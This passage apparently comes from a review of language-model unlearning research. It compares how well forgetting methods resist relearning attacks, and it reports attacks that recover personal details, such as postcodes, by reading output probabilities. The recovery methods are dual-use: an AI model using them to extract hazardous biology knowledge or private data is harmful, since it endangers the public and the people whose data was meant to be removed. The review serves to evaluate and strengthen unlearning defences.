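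*Open-MMUnlearning* also graded 13 metrics, using the same kind of test as Dorna and colleagues, but got very different results. BLEU, another word-overlap score, came first with 0.95. The truth ratio got 0.81 for faithfulness and 0.99 for relearning, compared with 0.95 and 0.43 in the text-only study. The paper did not test extraction strength. The high relearning grades may mean only that the unlearned models held little knowledge for relearning to uncover, so they are weak evidence that the metrics would detect hidden knowledge.

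Fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.63 and 0.60 for faithfulness, only slightly above the 0.5 that a useless metric would score. Yet they make up two-thirds of the forgetting measure used in the ranking after quantization and relearning. BLEU, the metric with the best grade, is not used to score the methods.

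## Methods built to survive relearning, and what papers now report

OpenUnlearning left relearning attacks out of its ranking of forgetting methods. Other researchers have compared methods under such attacks, and a few have designed methods to withstand them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested unlearned models against many kinds of attacks on their weights and activations, but measured only multiple-choice accuracy. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, also scored written answers and compared twelve methods, three of which they had helped develop.

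### Twelve methods under different attacks

The main comparison used Llama 3 8B and WMDP's biology questions. A second language model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. The share that did was 70% for the original model, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. ELM, which trains the model to answer as a novice would, had the highest share after unlearning, at 38%.

A low figure can also mean that the model no longer writes sensible answers to anything. When asked about a risk in synthesizing virus genomes, the NPO model only repeated "@nate". Fan and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. NPO and RMU had similar MMLU scores on it (72% and 76%), but NPO solved none of a set of school math problems, while RMU still solved 90%.

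They attacked these models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's forget set or on one of three unrelated tasks:

| WMDP accuracy, Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| After training on school math | 60% | 32% |
| After training on movie reviews | 53% | 36% |
| After training on sentence pairs | 70% | 35% |
| After training on the forget set | 69% | 79% |

With NPO, training the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another recovered as much knowledge as training on the forget set. That task teaches no virology, so the knowledge must have already been in the weights. With RMU, the unrelated tasks recovered almost nothing. Training on the forget set recovered the most, though some of that gain may be new learning.

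On these results, RMU is safer against customers who fine-tune a model for their own purposes, while NPO is slightly safer against a deliberate attack. The Llama models showed a similar reversal. In those models, a method's resistance to optimized prompts tracked its resistance to the forget-set attack more closely than it tracked resistance to unrelated fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues also ranked the methods by how little their scores rose under attack. This ranking favors methods that caused little forgetting to begin with, as well as methods that damaged the model too much for it to recover. IDK+AP, which trains a model to refuse, ranked above DPO on robustness but came last of the twelve methods on forgetting and utility combined.

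Four of the twelve methods include training designed for robustness, and three of them usually resisted attacks better. The exception was RMU with the adversarial training from Sheshadri and colleagues. One of the three successes, NPO with invariant risk minimization, used the school math problems during unlearning, so the math attack was an easier test for it.

### Preparing for small changes in the weights

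Another of the successes was NPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Fan and several coauthors had applied to unlearning in 2025. SAM simulates a small attack at every training step. It minimizes

max *L*<sub>forget</sub>(θ + δ) + α · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ), where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here θ is the model's weights, and ρ is the size of the largest weight change that the training is meant to withstand. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest, computes an update there, and applies it to the original weights. Ordinary unlearning may leave a model in a narrow minimum of the forgetting loss, so SAM aims for a wide one, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The main drawback is an extra gradient calculation at every step.

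Xiao and colleagues tested SAM and their own method, MCU, with Deeb and Roger's held-out test. They fine-tuned unlearned Llama 3.1 8B models on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. The scores below are the average probability of the correct option, in percent, before and after this fine-tuning. The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity, 64.0 on biology and 68.4 on Years.

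| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.7 → 57.7 | 29.2 → 61.9 | 25.8 → 62.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
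| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

SAM did little to protect NPO from relearning. On cybersecurity, the attack restored the original score with or without SAM. Fan and colleagues may have found a clearer benefit because their attack was shorter. They fine-tuned for 100 steps, while Xiao and colleagues made 100 passes through the WMDP data and 30 through Years. SAM prepares a model only for weight changes up to a certain size, and a long attack can exceed that size. Neither group adapted its attack to SAM.

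SAM worked much better when combined with CIR (described below). The cybersecurity score then rose by only 2.3 points under attack, the best result for that subject. But the combination can also weaken a model's general abilities. When Xiao and colleagues added SAM to RMU with CIR on biology, the score after the attack fell from 47.6 to 33.0, but the MMLU score also fell, from 63.7 to 57.2.

### Changing what relearning restores slowly

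Minor component unlearning (MCU) starts from an explanation of why relearning works so quickly. Xiao and colleagues ran the forget set through the model and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which its activations varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed less, but relearning reversed a much smaller share of their change.

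Their theory predicts the recovered share of the change along component *k* as

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σ<sub>*k*</sub>² · *T*)

where σ<sub>*k*</sub>² is the variance along that component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. If *c* · *T* is 1, a component with a variance of 4 recovers by 98% and one with a variance of 0.04 by only 4%. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear and assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

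MCU therefore removes the dominant components before calculating the forgetting loss. Suppose a word's activations measure 10 along a dominant direction and 0.5 along a minor one. MCU subtracts the dominant component, so the loss acts mostly on the minor one. MCU can modify RMU or MLP Breaking, which trains parts of each layer to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. Sondej and Yang's earlier method, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), applies a similar filter to the weight updates instead of the loss.

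Most of the protection in the table comes from CIR. It lowered MLP Breaking's cybersecurity score after the attack by 18.6 points, and MCU lowered it by another 5.6. Without CIR, MCU lowered the score by only 3.8. The test sets have only about 41 held-out questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so MCU's extra 3.3 points on biology amount to about one question.

Xiao and colleagues describe MCU as more reliable than SAM. With CIR, MCU had the lower score after the attack in four of six comparisons. The comparisons without CIR are harder to judge, partly because MLP Breaking with SAM has identical results on cybersecurity and Years in every column, almost certainly because of a copying error.

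MCU has little effect on general ability, since the MMLU score with CIR and MLP Breaking stayed within 1.3 points of the original 65.1 on all three subjects. But it needs more training to reach the same level of forgetting, taking 208 steps instead of 96 on cybersecurity and 231 instead of 154 on biology.

Xiao and colleagues adapted an attack to their defense, in which an attacker who has the original model fine-tunes the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. With CIR and MCU, the cybersecurity score rose from 25.8 to 28.7 and the biology score from 23.9 to 28.0. After gradient ascent, the same attack restored both scores to about the original level. But on cybersecurity it recovered less from the MCU model than ordinary fine-tuning had, so it wasn't the stronger test they intended. An attacker with the original model would also have no need to recover anything. A better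 test might target the minor components without using the original model.

A third approach replaces much of what the old weights contain. According to Fan and colleagues, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) transfers knowledge from the unlearned model into a student whose weights are partly noise. The student learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so knowledge that never appears in those outputs has no obvious way to reach it, and the noise damages any traces of that knowledge in the student's starting weights. The developer has to train the student enough to rebuild everything else the noise destroyed.

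### Telling suppressed knowledge from a broken model

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether it also destroys other abilities. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that leaves other abilities intact.

They looked for internal changes that would predict an attack's outcome before anyone ran it. One measure, mean PCA distance, tracks how far a model's average activations have moved from the original model's, using the original's top two principal components at each layer. In one experiment, they applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 removal requests in a row, then fine-tuned it on everything it was meant to forget. The data was scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5%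 on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Distance after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy, before → after relearning | Retain-set accuracy, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10<sup>−6</sup> | 9.6 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 5×10<sup>−6</sup> | 11.5 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 3×10<sup>−5</sup> | 133.2 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

Unlearning ruined only the third model, although all three looked ruined afterwards. The third model's much larger distance showed this before relearning. The forget-set scores are weak evidence that the first two had kept the knowledge, because the attack trained on the same data and there was no retrained model for comparison. Their recovery on the retain set is more convincing, because the relearning data didn't include it. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model, since forget-set accuracy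 ended above its original level, but extra training on the forget set is a simpler explanation.

A membership inference score was misleading for the third model. It rose to 74.5 after relearning, above the original model's 70.8, even though the third model could do almost nothing.

Gradient difference combined with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights, came closest to the ideal. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after fine-tuning on retain data. In a stronger version, it fell to 27.8% and recovered to 31.5% after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", but neither attack used the forget set, a tenth of which had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. The stronger version also damaged other abilities, losing 14 points on the retain set.

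The distance was 11.8 for the first WAGLE model, which barely recovered, and 11.5 for a gradient ascent model that recovered fully. The two attacks used different data, so the distance predicts little about recovery unless the attack is also known.

### Private details in the weights

Two studies from 2026 did compare their attacks with a retrained model. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 methods on personal details, such as email addresses, from the public archive of Enron employees' emails. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the emails and, in the main experiment, gave each method only 20% of the details to remove, because a real developer could rarely find them all. To recover the details, they asked for them directly, asked again after showing the model solved examples, and finally fine-tuned it on 50 examples.

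| Model or method | Direct question | With solved examples | After fine-tuning | Passes of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Retrained model | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 10 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 3 |
| DPO | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 3 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 10 |

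NPO gives the clearest evidence of shallow forgetting. Direct questions recovered almost nothing from the NPO model, but three passes of fine-tuning recovered 56.8% of the details, compared with 13.1% from the retrained model after the same fine-tuning. The comparison is less fair for gradient ascent, which got ten passes. Even ten passes recovered little from the RMU model, but its score on questions about ordinary news fell from 27.4 to 8.4, so it may have lost much of its ability to answer questions of any kind.

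Chen and colleagues also report that for 15 of the 19 methods, recovery after fine-tuning was more than 50 points higher than with direct questions. This gap is a poor measure of hidden knowledge because fine-tuning also helps a model produce details in the requested form. Even the target model, which had forgotten nothing, had a gap of 46 points.

Removing some of the details made the model forget others to nearly the same extent, and this forgetting was just as easy to reverse. When the model was fine-tuned after unlearning with gradient difference, recovery was 53.1% for details in the removal request and 53.3% for the rest. Who had emailed whom did not predict which other details the model would forget. Whether two details changed the weights in similar directions during training was a better predictor.

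*PrivUn* also runs a test on TOFU, using the invented authors' birth dates and birthplaces. Gradient ascent reduced correct answers to zero, and fine-tuning brought them back to 26.2% for the authors it had trained on. The retrained model reached only 2.1%, and it provides the control that Gupta and colleagues lacked when they attacked TOFU models with misleading prompts.

The second study, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, recovered private details without any fine-tuning. It used 400 invented people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and Canadian social insurance number. The auditor gives the unlearned model a question and the start of the answer, then reads the probabilities of the possible next characters. A model that had never seen the number would spread its guesses over all ten digits. Gradient ascent pushes the correct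 digit's probability down, often below all the others, so the auditor picks the *least* likely digit each time.

After KL minimization, the model answered ordinary questions with nonsense, but choosing the least likely letters and digits recovered about 97% of the postcode characters. The test covered only five people, with four questions about each, so the percentage is imprecise. The same procedure recovered no postcode characters from a retrained model, which rules out lucky guessing.

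An even simpler attack worked on models trained to say "I don't know". The auditor allowed only valid characters and chose the *most* likely ones. This cut the error score for birth years from 0.82 to 0.03, where 0 means every year is right. NPO was more resistant, though a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing. Rounding the weights alone recovered little.

For both attacks, the attacker must know the format and have access to the model's probabilities, but neither attack adds facts to the weights. The first exploits overcorrection, which a comparison with a retrained model should reveal.

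### What method papers report

Authors seem to run recovery tests mostly when robustness is their method's selling point. Fan and colleagues compare twelve methods and list the tests reported in each method's original paper. Five of the papers included attacks on the weights. Four of those five methods were designed for robustness, and the fifth was SimNPO. The list shows no attacks on the weights or through prompts for gradient difference, NPO, DPO and IDK+AP. It may miss results in appendices. For example, it shows only prompt attacks for RMU, although the WMDP paper's appendix included a fine-tuning test of RMU's predecessor.

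Reporting still varies widely among three 2026 papers that propose unlearning methods. This sample is too small and unsystematic to show how common any practice is.

Xiao and colleagues focus on relearning. Their main results table has a column for accuracy after relearning, while the attack on activations is in an appendix. The appendix also contains the full comparison with SAM, including the cybersecurity result where SAM beat MCU. In the main text, they describe SAM's benefits only as limited and inconsistent.

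In the main text, Chen and colleagues also report relearning for their own method, which pulls the model's activations from layer 20 onward toward those of the model before fine-tuning. The attack recovered 34.1% of the private details it had trained on and 30.4% of the others. That is well below NPO's 56.8% but more than twice the retrained model's 13.1%. Utility stayed at the target model's level. The method needs a version of the model from before it learned the private data, so it has no direct equivalent for knowledge from pretraining.

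*BLADE* uses "robust" to mean that the model stays usable after larger or repeated removals. Its main robustness results come from enlarging MUSE's News forget set fourfold and from making four removal requests in a row. It remained stable in both cases, while the strongest competing method collapsed. These tests address a weakness that the MUSE paper had reported in its baselines, but they don't measure whether someone can recover the forgotten text.

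BLADE makes the model less certain about each token of the forget set and stops once the uncertainty is high enough. This should avoid some of the overcorrection that exposed the postcodes. On TOFU, answers graded by a language model showed almost no leakage. But BLADE uses LoRA, so switching off the added weights restores the original model, which the paper presents as an advantage. Anyone who downloads the added weights separately from the original ones can do the same. A developer who wants to release the model would have to merge the two sets of weights first and then run a relearning attack on the result.
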